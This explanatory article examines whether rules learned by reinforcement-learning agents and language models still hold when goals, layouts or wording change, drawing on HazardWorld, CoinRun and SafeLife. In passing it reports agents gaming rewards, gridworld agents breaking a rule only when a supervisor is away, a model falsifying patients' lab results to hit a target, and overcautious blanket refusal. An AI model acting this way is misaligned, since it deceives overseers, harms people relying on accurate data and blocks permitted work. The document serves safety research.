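# Do learned rule-following skills transfer when the task changes but the rules stay?

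## What does it mean for rule-following to transfer to a new task?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding it for results. Developers usually also care how the agent gets those results. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020) give the example of a cleaning robot that must not knock over the television, even if the television stands on the best path for cleaning the house. Researchers call such a rule a constraint. A rule applies whatever job the agent is doing, but the agent learns to obey it while doing one job or a few, and only testing can show whether it still obeys when the job changes.

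Suppose an agent in a simulated building learns, over many rounds of training (episodes), to fetch a ball without stepping on patches of lava on the floor. Its operators then send it to another room for a key, and the rule about lava still applies. If the agent walks around the lava on its way to the key, its rule-following has transferred. If it walks across the lava, it learned something narrower than the rule, even if it always avoided lava when fetching the ball. This example is a simplified version of HazardWorld, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built for agents that receive rules in English.

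### What changes and what stays

Rule-following transfers when an agent obeys a rule on a task that played no part in training it to obey that rule. A task is a goal together with the layout, wording and tools the agent works with. The goal is what the agent's operators ask or reward it to achieve, such as fetching the ball. A rule here is separate from both the goal and the task. Unlike an instruction, it specifies only what the agent must avoid, and the agent has to find its own way to the reward.

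A task's goal can change while the rule stays the same, for example from a ball to a key. This also changes which actions earn reward and where crossing lava would increase it.

A task's layout can change while its goal stays the same. In Procgen, a suite of video games for testing agents, agents train on a fixed set of 200 levels and then face the game's full range, according to *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). A new layout tests whether an agent follows a rule only if it contains an opportunity, a point where the agent could break the rule and doing so would help it reach the goal. If the rule is to avoid lava, a room with lava in a far corner tests very little because crossing the lava wouldn't help the agent.

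The wording of a rule can change, for example from "do not touch lava" to "lava hurts, so stay off it". Some agents receive their instructions in a formal notation instead of English, such as linear temporal logic, which expresses what must happen always, eventually or in a certain order.

The setting can change as well, from conversation to using software tools or controlling a robot. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) gives the example of a banking assistant that may transfer money only to a recipient whom the account holder named. A language model can state that rule correctly in a chat and still break it once it has a working payment tool, sending real money to someone the account holder did not name.

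Several of these changes often happen together. Sending the agent to another room for a key changes both the goal and the layout, so we can't tell which change caused a failure without testing each one separately.

Changing the rule itself, say from one about lava to one about water, tests whether an agent can adopt a rule it never practised. A poor result on such a test is not evidence that an old rule failed to transfer, so these results are useful here mainly as a comparison.

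### The constrained Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe an agent with a goal and a rule as a constrained Markov decision process. Its parts are these:

- A state s describes the world at one moment: where the agent stands, where the lava and the ball lie.
- An action a is something the agent can do in that state, such as a step to the left. The state and the action together fix the probabilities of the next state.
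- The reward R(s, a) is a number that measures progress on the goal, for instance 1 for picking up the ball.
- The cost C(s, a) is a separate number for breaking the rule, for instance 1 for each step onto lava and 0 for every other step.
- The limit h is the amount of cost that the rule allows.

The agent's policy, π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The expected reward, J_R, is the total reward in an episode, averaged over many episodes. The expected cost, J_C, is the same average for costs. Most versions also discount later steps by multiplying each step's reward and cost by a factor slightly below 1 for every step that has passed. The agent's problem is to maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ h.

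In this notation, C and h make up the rule, and R is the goal. Changing the goal means replacing R with a new reward R′ while keeping C and h the same. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) apply the same structure to driving in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. One driver wants to turn left and another wants to turn right, but both keep their distance from other cars. A third driver who wants to go straight should also keep their distance.

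Yang and colleagues measure rule-following by the excess violation, max(0, J_C − h), where h is the limit the rule sets. Suppose the rule allows one lava step per episode, so h = 1, and an agent takes 0, 1, 2 and 5 lava steps over four episodes. Ignoring discounting, J_C is the average number of lava steps per episode, 8/4 = 2, so the excess violation is max(0, 2 − 1) = 1. An agent that averages half a lava step scores max(0, 0.5 − 1) = 0, so staying further below the limit doesn't improve the score.

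The limit applies to the average, so episodes with no lava steps offset the one with five. Calculating the excess for each episode before averaging would give (0 + 0 + 1 + 4)/4 = 1.25 for the same behaviour. With h = 0, no episode can offset another because costs cannot be negative, so the rule becomes a plain prohibition. An agent that never moves also has an excess violation of zero, so this measure should be reported with J_R.

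### Why a constraint differs from a negative reward

If touching lava subtracts points from the reward instead of counting as a separate cost, whether the agent avoids lava can depend on its goal. The agent then maximizes R − wC, where w is a fixed penalty. Suppose a shortcut crosses one tile of lava and is worth 1 extra point when the agent fetches the ball and 3 extra points when it fetches the key. With w = 2, the shortcut to the ball loses a point overall, so the agent goes around. The shortcut to the key gains a point, so the agent crosses. The penalty is the same in both tasks, and in either one the agent would cross a lava tile to earn more than 2 extra points. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs (2025)* describes the weight on a cost as the "price" of violating the constraint. Under a constraint with h = 0, the shortcut is unavailable for both goals.

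In theory, setting the penalty at 100 is enough to enforce a plain prohibition in a world this small. It is less reliable in training, where Yang and colleagues warn that large penalties can destabilize learning and leave an agent that does not move.

Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how narrow the workable range of penalty weights can be. Their agent had to reach a location in a simulated arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, and they tried seven weights, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times it. All seven produced agents that met the requirement, which hardly interfered with navigation. They then added a second requirement, to stay out of lava 99% of the time, and trained an agent for each of the 49 pairs of weights. The lava lay in the agent's way, and only two of the 49 agents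 met both requirements and navigated well. With a third requirement, to avoid running out of energy, none of the 343 combinations succeeded.

When a rule allows a limited amount of something, a penalty that enforces it for one goal may fail for another. Suppose the agent may cross lava in at most half of its episodes (h = 0.5). Under this rule, the best policy for fetching the ball is to cross half the time. The agent does best by always crossing if the penalty is below 1 and by never crossing if it is above 1. It is indifferent only when the penalty is exactly 1, which puts crossing half the time among its best options. For fetching the key, the penalty must be exactly 3, so no single penalty works for both goals even though the rule is the same. Lindner and colleagues prove that, in general, two goals under the same constraints may have no shared penalty that makes the correct behaviour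 optimal for both.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, reach a similar conclusion about machine learning in general. A penalty coefficient sets the trade-off between the objective and the requirement, and so determines the level of compliance only indirectly. Coefficients therefore rarely transfer from one problem to another. A stated limit transfers more naturally because it is expressed in the units of what it limits, such as lava steps per episode.

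In practice, many algorithms for constrained problems do use a penalty, but they raise it while J_C is above the limit and lower it when J_C falls below, so its final size suits the goal used in training. So although the formalism states the rule separately from the goal, it does not guarantee that a trained agent will keep the two separate. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a model can satisfy a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data.

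### Known parts in new pairings

An agent that has only fetched balls may fail when asked to fetch a key for reasons unrelated to lava, such as not recognizing the key. A cleaner test combines familiar goals and rules in a new way. The grid below has three goals and three rules. The agent trains on eight of the nine pairings, and the ninth is held out of training and used only for the test.

| | Do not touch lava | Do not touch water | Do not touch grass |
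|---|---|---|---|
| **Fetch the ball** | training | training | training |
| **Fetch the box** | training | training | training |
| **Fetch the key** | held out | training | training |

Before the test, the agent has fetched keys while avoiding water and grass, and has avoided lava while fetching balls and boxes. Success in the held-out cell is an example of compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of known parts. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, define such a test as one in which none of the combinations appear in training, but all of the parts and ways of joining them do. In one of their examples, a model that has learned from "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" must work out "jump twice and turn left".

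The second condition is easy to violate by accident. If the testers add a column for ice and the agent has never seen a rule about ice, the problem is no longer compositional, according to the distinction in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles (2023)*. The same paper also shows that familiarity with the parts is not enough, because a neural network that had learned to reconstruct images of small figures almost perfectly failed on new combinations of figures it had already seen. The opening example, with its unfamiliar key, is harder than the grid because the agent has to cope with a new goal as well as a new pairing.

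### How language models learn rules

Language models learn to predict text mostly from large collections of writing, and developers then adjust the models' behaviour in post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups post-training methods into three families, and much of the evidence on rules and language models depends on which family the developers used.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict examples of good responses piece by piece. To teach a rule this way, developers choose examples that comply with it. Yu, for instance, let a model attempt a set of jobs with software tools, kept only the runs in which it finished the job without breaking the written policy, and trained the model on those.

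Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request, one marked as better. Direct preference optimization, a common variant, makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one, using the model's earlier probabilities as the baseline. Unlike imitation of good runs, this gives the model examples of what to avoid. In Yu's version, the worse response is a run that broke the policy, cut off just after the forbidden action.

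Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rewards a model's own attempts when they pass a check by a program. *Tulu 3 (2024)*, which introduced the name, used this kind of check in place of the usual learned model of human preferences. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the correct one, and it can run tests on code.

What the model learns about a rule depends on what the program checks. Tests that check only whether code runs correctly give no signal about whether the model followed a rule on how to write it. A policy checker, a program that decides from an agent's actions whether it broke a written rule, can supply that signal. Yu writes the combined reward as u − λv, where u is 1 for a finished job and 0 otherwise, v counts the forbidden actions, and λ is a fixed weight. This is the penalty form again, with the same risk that breaking a rule raises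 the total reward if it helps finish the job. Yu avoids this risk by never optimizing the combined reward directly and counting a run as a good example only if u = 1 and v = 0.

The training method can also affect how well a model handles new combinations. Fu and Liu trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on SCAN, a benchmark that turns commands into sequences of actions. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model got 69.0% correct on a test of new combinations with "turn left" and 11.9% on a test with longer sequences. Adding reinforcement learning that rewarded only exactly correct answers raised these scores to 71.5% and 18.5%. The fine-tuned models' errors tended to reproduce combinations common in training. The gains are modest, and they are only indirect evidence about obedience, because SCAN tests how well a model recombines known parts and contains no rule that a model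 could benefit from breaking.

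## Why can a rule learned on one task stay tied to that task's goal?

An agent that never touches lava while fetching a ball may have learned nothing about avoiding lava in general. Its obedience may depend on the goal of fetching the ball, in which case a new goal would change how well it obeys. This dependence is goal-rule entanglement, and it can arise in at least three ways, all of which look like obedience during training. The agent may know only a route that happens to be safe. It may treat touching lava as a penalty to weigh against the reward for crossing. Or it may always avoid an action that the rule forbids only in some circumstances.

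### A safe route with no rule behind it

Suppose the shortest path to the ball runs along a wall, well away from the lava. An agent that learns only this path will never break the rule against touching lava, but it also has no reason to notice lava during training. If its operators then send it for a key on the far side of the lava, it won't have learned to avoid the lava.

In one small test world from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), two agents trained for a million steps on a single map, where they had to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. On a test map with the bridge shifted by one cell, they averaged −72.5 and −78.5 points. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put the maximum score at about 40 in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. The agents behaved erratically on the test map, sometimes running straight at the lava and sometimes bumping into the same wall for a whole episode.

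Training on many maps does not remove the problem. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) used 5-by-5 grids with one lava tile and one goal. The agent gained a point for reaching the goal and lost one for walking into the lava. Even after training on 1,000 maps, a standard agent walked into lava on some new ones. Both experiments changed the layout and kept the goal, so they directly show only that rule-following can be tied to a map. But a new goal usually sends the agent along a new route, which would expose the same weakness.

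Safe behaviour can also come from a misunderstanding. Çağatan and Zhao rebuilt the gridworlds as text for language models, including one that tests whether a model resists interruption. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden measure of safety, which is about the maximum. Its reasoning showed that it mistook the interruption tile for an item to collect and walked into it. This score isn't evidence that the model would accept interruption on a task where it understood what the tile did.

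### A rule learned as a price

Suppose the agent does learn about lava, from a reward that adds 20 points for reaching the goal and subtracts 1 for each step and 5 for stepping on lava. A short route crosses one lava tile, and a longer one goes around it.

| Goal | Route | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball (old goal) | across the lava, 4 steps | 20 − 4 − 5 | 11 |
| Ball (old goal) | around it, 8 steps | 20 − 8 | **12** |
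| Key (new goal) | across the lava, 4 steps | 20 − 4 − 5 | **11** |
| Key (new goal) | around it, 12 steps | 20 − 12 | 8 |

An agent that maximizes its total points crosses the lava whenever that saves more than 5 steps. The shortcut saves 4 steps on the way to the ball and 8 on the way to the key, so the agent goes around the lava for the ball and across it for the key. The 20 points for reaching the goal don't affect this choice, because the agent collects them on either route. The goal's value would matter only if there were no safe route, and then a more valuable goal would justify crossing more lava.

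Under a hard constraint, the agent takes the 12-step route to the key and collects 8 points. Raising the penalty to 9 would also keep it off the lava on the way to the key, because crossing would earn only 7 points. But if the safe route to a different goal takes 14 steps, the agent would cross the lava despite the higher penalty, since crossing would earn 7 points and the safe route only 6.

This happens in trained agents as well as in theory. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) found that in environments where an agent could earn more reward, the penalty had to be larger for the constraint to hold. In *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019), Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at various target speeds while using little power. No fixed weight on power worked well at every speed. With a weight of 0.001, the robot matched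 a target of 0.1 metres per second but fell 0.1 short of a target of 0.5. With a weight of 0.0003, it came within 0.01 of the 0.5 target but overshot the 0.1 target by 0.21.

The robot in that experiment had to trade power use against the required speed. When Bohez and colleagues made the target speed a constraint and let the training adjust the weight, the robot stayed within 0.05 of every target up to 0.5. At 0.6, which was outside its training range, it fell 0.04 short and used more than twice as much power as at 0.5. Training with a constraint helped the robot meet the goals it had practised, but did not guarantee similar performance on others.

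A penalty may also apply only some of the time. In another *AI Safety Gridworlds* environment, agents lost 30 points for stepping on a certain tile if a supervisor was present, and nothing otherwise. Both agents learned to take the shortcut across the tile whenever the supervisor was away.

It is harder to say whether language models follow a rule only when the expected penalty for breaking it exceeds the gain. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) draws on the economist Gary Becker's theory of deterrence to describe how such a model would behave. Its compliance should rise with the size and likelihood of the penalty, and the wording of the rule should not matter. Rival theories hold that the authority behind a rule or the social norm it expresses does matter.

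In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) put 12 models under pressure to hit targets they could not reach honestly. In one scenario, a model had to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of the other 25. Across 40 scenarios, the share of runs with deliberate violations ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20.

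These violations fit the idea that a large enough gain outweighs a rule, but the benchmark does not vary the size of the gain, so it cannot show a threshold like the 5 steps above. It does vary how firmly the prompt demands the result, with inconsistent effects. The firmer prompt raised gpt-oss-120b's violation rate from 27.5% to 45% of runs but lowered GPT-5.5's from 25% to 17.5%.

### Avoiding the action altogether

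An agent may learn a rule without its exception. Suppose the rule is "do not step on lava without fireproof boots". If no boots appear in training, "never step on lava" fits every episode just as well. This stricter rule did not hurt the agent's performance in training, because the old goal never required crossing lava. But the agent will fail on a new task where it must put on nearby boots and cross lava to reach the goal. Counting violations will not detect this failure, because an agent that never steps on lava never breaks the original rule.

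The banking assistant that may pay only recipients named by the account holder could fail in the same way, by refusing every payment. If a developer trains it only on forbidden payments, refusing is always the correct response during training. The training examples therefore have to include both payments the rule permits and payments it forbids, and the same applies to any other action a rule restricts.

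Raising the penalty for a violation can push an agent towards avoidance. In one environment, *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) found that agents trained with a penalty weight of 1 broke the constraint on a massive scale, while those trained with a weight of 5 never learned to earn any reward. Bohez and colleagues' robot stood still at every target speed when they used the highest weight on power that they tried. These examples illustrate the tendency, but the agents failed at the goals they were training on, so the results don't show that avoidance carried over to a new task.

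Kenton and colleagues came closer to that by training a second network to recognize moves that led straight into lava and letting it veto the agent's choices on new maps. The agent hit lava less often. But with more than 100 training maps, it also reached the goal less often than an agent without the veto, possibly because the network blocked safe moves too.

### Goal misgeneralization

In a closely related failure, an agent carries the wrong goal into a new environment. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned points, and it was worth 10. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, and the coin was always at the far right.

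In the test levels, where the coin was placed at random, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, and going right was apparently easier to learn. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents collected it far more reliably in the tests.

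*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) later proved a general version of this result. If situations that distinguish the intended goal from its substitute are rare enough in training, an agent can pursue the substitute and still earn nearly the best possible average reward. The paper also proves that training is robust to this problem if it instead minimizes the agent's worst expected shortfall from the best achievable result, so that a rare situation counts as much as a common one.

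An agent that misses the coin might have the wrong goal, or it might be unable to play the new level. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path is under two explanations. The first is that the agent was pursuing a goal, with the probability averaged over all the goals it might have had. The second is that the path came from a "device", a fixed mapping from observations to actions. The agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward and its path is more probable under the first explanation.

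The method was tested on paths constructed in a 20-by-20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced them. For a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the problem in a way that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. A model misgeneralizes its goal if its behaviour in the new setting fits some other goal and it is still capable of achieving the intended one. They count a model as capable if a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well. Langosco and colleagues do not require this capability, which an agent can lack even when it heads purposefully for the wrong place.

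### From a wrong goal to a lost rule

The explanation for goals also fits rules well. In CoinRun, the coin and the right-hand wall always appeared together, and in the ball-fetching example, the learned route was also the safe one. The remedy should apply to rules too. Instead of placing coins randomly, training would include episodes in which the quickest way to the goal crosses lava.

The method for detecting the failure carries over less well. An agent with the wrong goal earns little reward on the test, which is part of Langosco and colleagues' definition. An agent that has lost a rule may earn more reward than an obedient one, because it takes the shortcut and still collects the key. In that case, only its cost reveals the failure.

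An agent that crosses lava whenever the reward outweighs the penalty is doing exactly what its reward function favours, for both the ball and the key, so the fault lies in the reward rather than in misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues distinguish wrong feedback from correct feedback that fits several goals. A memorized route and a blanket ban result from the second kind, and more varied training can correct them. If the penalty is wrong, variety alone would only teach the agent more precisely when crossing lava increases its reward.

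Capability also needs a different check. An agent that walks through lava to the key looks purposeful whether it ignores the lava or fails to recognize it. Çağatan and Zhao describe a run in which GPT-5-mini correctly identified the lava tiles, wrongly concluded that it was lined up with the gap between them, and stepped up into the lava. That was a capability failure, but a count of violations would not distinguish it from other violations. Shah and colleagues' criterion is more useful here because it considers whether the agent could, with a little tuning, take the safe route to this goal.

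Among Shah and colleagues' own examples, InstructGPT comes closest to showing a lost rule. OpenAI trained this language model to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training contained few harmful questions, so the goal "give an informative answer" fitted nearly all of it. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, and they may have preferred the harmful answer. If so, the model learned to give the answers they preferred, so it is unclear whether this example counts as a lost rule.

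### Can a test establish that an agent learned a rule?

All these failures are possible because a finite training record fits more than one rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* that tests have the same problem. They rely on the philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 argument, which is based on his reading of Wittgenstein.

Suppose a woman has only ever added numbers below 57. She now adds 68 and 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that her past sums also fit another function, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Her past sums don't show whether she meant addition or quus by "plus", so the sceptic asks what justifies answering 125 rather than 5.

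Barman and colleagues apply the sceptic's argument about past sums to a model's training data. Success on that data is consistent with many rules, and success on held-out examples only adds a finite number of cases. They conclude that held-out accuracy is not sufficient evidence that a model has acquired a rule. To the objection that the model has a disposition to add, which covers new cases too, they reply that the sceptic can then ask how anyone knows the disposition is to add and not to "quadd".

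Their experiments found behaviour much like quus. Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, was trained on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. It got 76% of sums right in that range and none right when the numbers were one or two digits longer. With an added signal marking the position of each digit, it got 73% right at those lengths and 34% right when the numbers were three or four digits longer than in training. In another experiment, the larger Qwen3-32B received a written procedure for addition and got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right. It followed the procedure correctly in only 24 of those 90, which shows that a model can give correct answers without applying the rule correctly. These are fairly small models working without tools, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of the best current systems.

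Whether the argument rules out testing depends on the question being asked. Kripke asks what fact makes it true that the woman meant addition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* calls the constitution demand. No test could answer that. But the problem applies to people as much as to models. It also applies to the tests that Barman and colleagues propose instead, such as asking a model to state a general formula and then use it on new numbers, because those tests are finite too. Since the argument counts equally against every test, it gives no reason to prefer one to another.

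A community keeps correcting a person who misuses "plus", while a benchmark compares a model with past judgments about a fixed set of cases. That is a good reason to keep checking an agent after its release, though the earlier tests still have value.

The argument is sound as a point about evidence, but much less drastic. Asking for 68 + 57 is enough to rule out quus. Countless other rivals to addition remain, but most are inventions that no training process is likely to produce. The rivals that matter are the ones training does produce, such as the one in the lava example. "Avoid lava unless crossing saves more than 5 steps" has the same form as quus, and an ordinary reward function led to it. If no shortcut in training saved more than 4 steps, this rule and the real one fit the training record equally well. They would also fit a million held-out episodes with equally small savings, so telling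 them apart requires an episode with a larger saving, and one with a shortcut that saves 8 steps is enough.

The same approach works for the other rivals to "do not step on lava without fireproof boots":

| What the agent may have learned | Why training did not reveal it | A test that would |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the path along the wall | The path never crossed lava | Put lava on the path, with a way around it |
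| Cross lava only if it saves more than 5 steps | No shortcut saved more than 4 | Offer shortcuts that save 6 steps or more |
| Never step on lava | No boots ever appeared | Provide boots and a goal beyond the lava |

Langosco and colleagues had a CoinRun agent whose behaviour fitted both "go right" and "go to the end wall". To test which goal it had learned, they made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which ruled out the wall as its goal.

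Such tests depend on someone thinking of the right rival explanation. Shah and colleagues point out that countless features of the world stay fixed throughout training, and that any of them could matter when it changes. Predicting what an agent has learned would narrow the search. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attempts this for goals by studying how an agent's training history affects which of two objects it will choose. For now, a passed test supports a claim only against the rival explanations it ruled out. For example, it can show that an agent keeps off lava even when crossing would save it 20 steps.

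## Do rules learned in simulated worlds hold for new goals and layouts?

Yang and colleagues' 2021 HazardWorld benchmark is the most direct test of this question in a simulated world. This early work used small networks that learned what English rules mean from fewer than 800 sentences, but it is still useful because, unlike its closest successors, it changes the rewards between training and testing. The best agent retained most of its ability to follow the rules under the new rewards, but only with a separate network for interpreting the rules and more training for the rest of the agent.

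### The HazardWorld test

In the grid version, the agent moves around a 13-by-13 map and sees only the 7-by-7 area around it. The map has a ball, a box and a key to collect, and patches of lava, water and grass. Each episode comes with one rule in English. A budgetary rule limits how often the agent may step on something, such as allowing it to step on lava at most five times. A relational rule sets a minimum distance the agent must keep from something. A sequential rule takes effect after some event, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass." Crowdworkers wrote the rules in their own words, producing 984 usable texts.

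The agent trained on 787 of these texts and 10,000 random maps, then was tested on the other 197 texts and 5,000 new maps. In training, the ball was worth 1 point, the box 2 and the key 3. In the test, the key was worth −3, so the agent had to avoid the item it had learned to value most. The environment also stopped penalizing violations, so the agent had to rely on what it had already learned about the rules.

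A second version puts a simulated robot among obstacles, some of them moving, and uses 2,381 rule texts. Its test maps add four new goal locations.

### How POLCO separates the rule from the goal

Yang and colleagues' agent, POLCO, consists of two networks. One of them, the constraint interpreter, takes in the rule and the agent's current view and produces a mask and an estimate of how many violations the rule allows. The mask is a grid with a 1 in every cell that contains the forbidden thing and a 0 elsewhere. For sequential rules, the interpreter also keeps a memory of where the agent has been so that, for example, water appears in the mask only after the agent has walked on grass.

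The policy network chooses the agent's moves based on the view, the mask, the limit and a second grid that tracks the budget. If the rule allows five lava steps, every lava cell in this grid starts at −5. Each lava step raises these values by one, and they reach 0 when the agent has used up its allowance.

The interpreter trains first, learning to predict the true masks and limits while an agent moves at random. The policy network then trains on the reward, with costs that come from the interpreter's masks instead of the environment. Yang and colleagues separated these stages because a policy that trains alongside an unfinished interpreter adapts to the interpreter's mistakes. When the rewards changed, they froze the interpreter and trained only the policy further.

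The comparison agent was an end-to-end model of nearly the same size, trained with the same algorithm for constrained problems. Its single network took in the view and the rule text together and produced a move, with no mask or budget grid in between.

### Results with the new rewards

In the grid, POLCO earned more reward than the end-to-end agent and had a lower excess violation for every type of rule. The end-to-end agent also mostly failed to collect reward, and Yang and colleagues concluded that it could not transfer its understanding of the rules to the new task. Across both versions, they report that POLCO achieved up to 11 times the reward and 1.8 times fewer violations than other approaches. It did better in most but not all of the robot tests, and the results have no error bars.

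Changing the goal may explain only part of the gap. In another test, Yang and colleagues kept the training rewards and changed only the rule texts, and POLCO again had the lowest excess violation. So the end-to-end agent was worse at following unfamiliar sentences even when the goal stayed the same. Comparing how much each agent's excess violation grew when the rewards changed would measure transfer better.

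POLCO also handled several rules at once, although it had trained on one at a time. Yang and colleagues added the masks together, without further training or changes to the rewards.

They then removed parts of the agent to see which ones mattered, and supplied the true masks and limits so that the interpreter's errors would not affect the results. The full agent averaged 5.12% more reward and 2.22% fewer violations than the reduced versions. Removing the mask raised the excess violation by 66.67%, though from a level close to zero. The experiment shows that a correct mask helps, but not how often the interpreter's own masks were correct.

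### The case for a separate rule module

The strength of POLCO's design is that its interpreter receives only the view and the rule, never the goal. The interpreter was trained on data from an agent that moved at random, so it could not learn a shortcut based on a habitual route to the ball. Its predictions of which cells are forbidden should stay the same when the key no longer earns a reward. This removes one way that a learned rule can become tied to a particular goal.

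The policy network learned to respect the mask while pursuing one set of rewards, so its obedience can still be tied to those rewards. Nothing in the design stops it from entering a marked cell to get a better item. The HazardWorld results don't show whether it did, because the policy trained further on the new rewards before the final measurement. The ability to recognize a violation carried over unchanged, but the policy partly relearned to obey, guided by the interpreter's penalties.

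The test was also fairly easy. The hazards and types of rule were the same as in training, and only the wording was new. No item in the grid became more valuable, so an agent that would cross lava only for a large enough gain had no new reason to cross it. A harder test would raise the ball's value from 1 point to 10 and put lava in front of it.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of having two networks. POLCO's interpreter learned from labels that marked the forbidden cells, and its policy had a running count of violations. The end-to-end agent had neither. Some of POLCO's advantage may come from this extra information, which a single network could also use.

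### Better judges of violations

HazardWorld's successors have mostly improved the part that recognizes violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the interpreter with two pretrained language models. GPT-3.5 condenses the rule, then a smaller model converts the condensed rule and a written description of the agent's situation into vectors. The system records a violation if the two vectors are similar enough.

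On random HazardWorld maps, this method caught 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of the violations it recorded were real. On a map with only one safe path through the lava, agents averaged 3.2 violations per episode with the shortening step and 6.8 without it.

Lou and colleagues also replaced the smaller language model with a recurrent network that had no general language training. It judged violations so badly that the agent's training collapsed. But when the environment supplied the true costs, an agent with the same kind of network performed very well. Recognizing violations was the difficult part, and an agent with a reliable signal could learn to obey without understanding English well. This is a good argument for using a separate module to recognize violations wherever the environment doesn't supply that signal.

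Some rules depend on events across a whole episode, such as a ban on touching lava after touching grass. In *From Text to Trajectory*, Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on more than 200 such rules by matching records of episodes with the rules they broke. The model also assigns part of a violation's cost to earlier steps that made it more likely. Agents trained on the model's predicted costs had violation rates per episode up to four times lower than those of agents trained on the true cost, which arrived only at the moment of violation.

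Dong and colleagues then used the model, without adjusting it, to supply costs in LavaWall, a world with different hazards. An agent trained there on the predicted costs broke rules about as rarely as one trained on the true costs. As in HazardWorld, the component that identifies violations transferred, but the policy needed retraining. The goal in LavaWall was the same as before, and Lou and colleagues did not test changed rewards either, so these results provide little evidence about new goals.

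### Filters that leave the policy alone

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes a more recent design that avoids retraining a robot's policy by placing a filter between the policy and the motors. The policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Adding a safety rule to the instruction can have little effect on what these models do, which is one reason to enforce the rule separately.

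The filter scores each movement that the policy proposes. Let h be a number that is negative whenever the robot is breaking the rule, such as its distance from a glass minus a required 2 centimetres. A movement's score is the filter's estimate of the lowest value h would reach if the robot made that movement and then acted as safely as it could. Suppose that after one movement, h would be 6, then 2, then −1, even if the robot acted as safely as possible. The score is −1, so the filter blocks the movement. If the values after another movement would be 6, 4 and 3, its score is 3 and the filter allows it. In practice, the filter requires the score to be above zero by a small margin, and when it blocks a movement, it looks for the closest alternative with an acceptable score.

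The filter receives the camera images and the rule but not the robot's instruction, so, as with POLCO's interpreter, the stated goal cannot directly influence its output. A new goal could still take the robot into situations that were rare in the filter's training, where its estimates might be wrong.

In simulated pick-and-place, table-wiping and block-stacking tasks, the filter reduced rule violations and showed what Tabbara and colleagues call partial transfer to unseen rules from familiar families. This was roughly the state of language-based rule modules in August 2026. Because they measured transfer to new rules, the results are only indirect evidence about whether an old rule holds under a new goal.

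### New layouts without a written rule

Agents can also learn caution from penalties, without a rule stated in words. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, tested this in a grid where cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns points by building patterns in marked cells or clearing red ones. Fragile green patterns nearby earn it no points, and the test is whether it leaves them intact. A program generates the levels, and each agent played 100 fixed test levels of each type 10 times.

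During training, some agents lost λ points for every cell that differed from its starting state, except their own cells and goals. In the table, damage measures how much the green cells differ from how they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Both columns show percentages of the maximum.

| Level type | λ | Task done | Damage to green patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing, static | 0 | 76 | 27 |
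| Clearing, static | 1 | 70 | 19 |
| Clearing, static | 2 | 53 | 10 |
| Building, static | 0 | 48 | 35 |
| Building, static | 1 | 42 | 21 |
| Building, static | 2 | 27 | 13 |
| Clearing, with random growth | 0 | 76 | 28 |
| Clearing, with random growth | 0.5 | 70 | 23 |
| Clearing, with random growth | 1 | 29 | 10 |
| Clearing, with random growth | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

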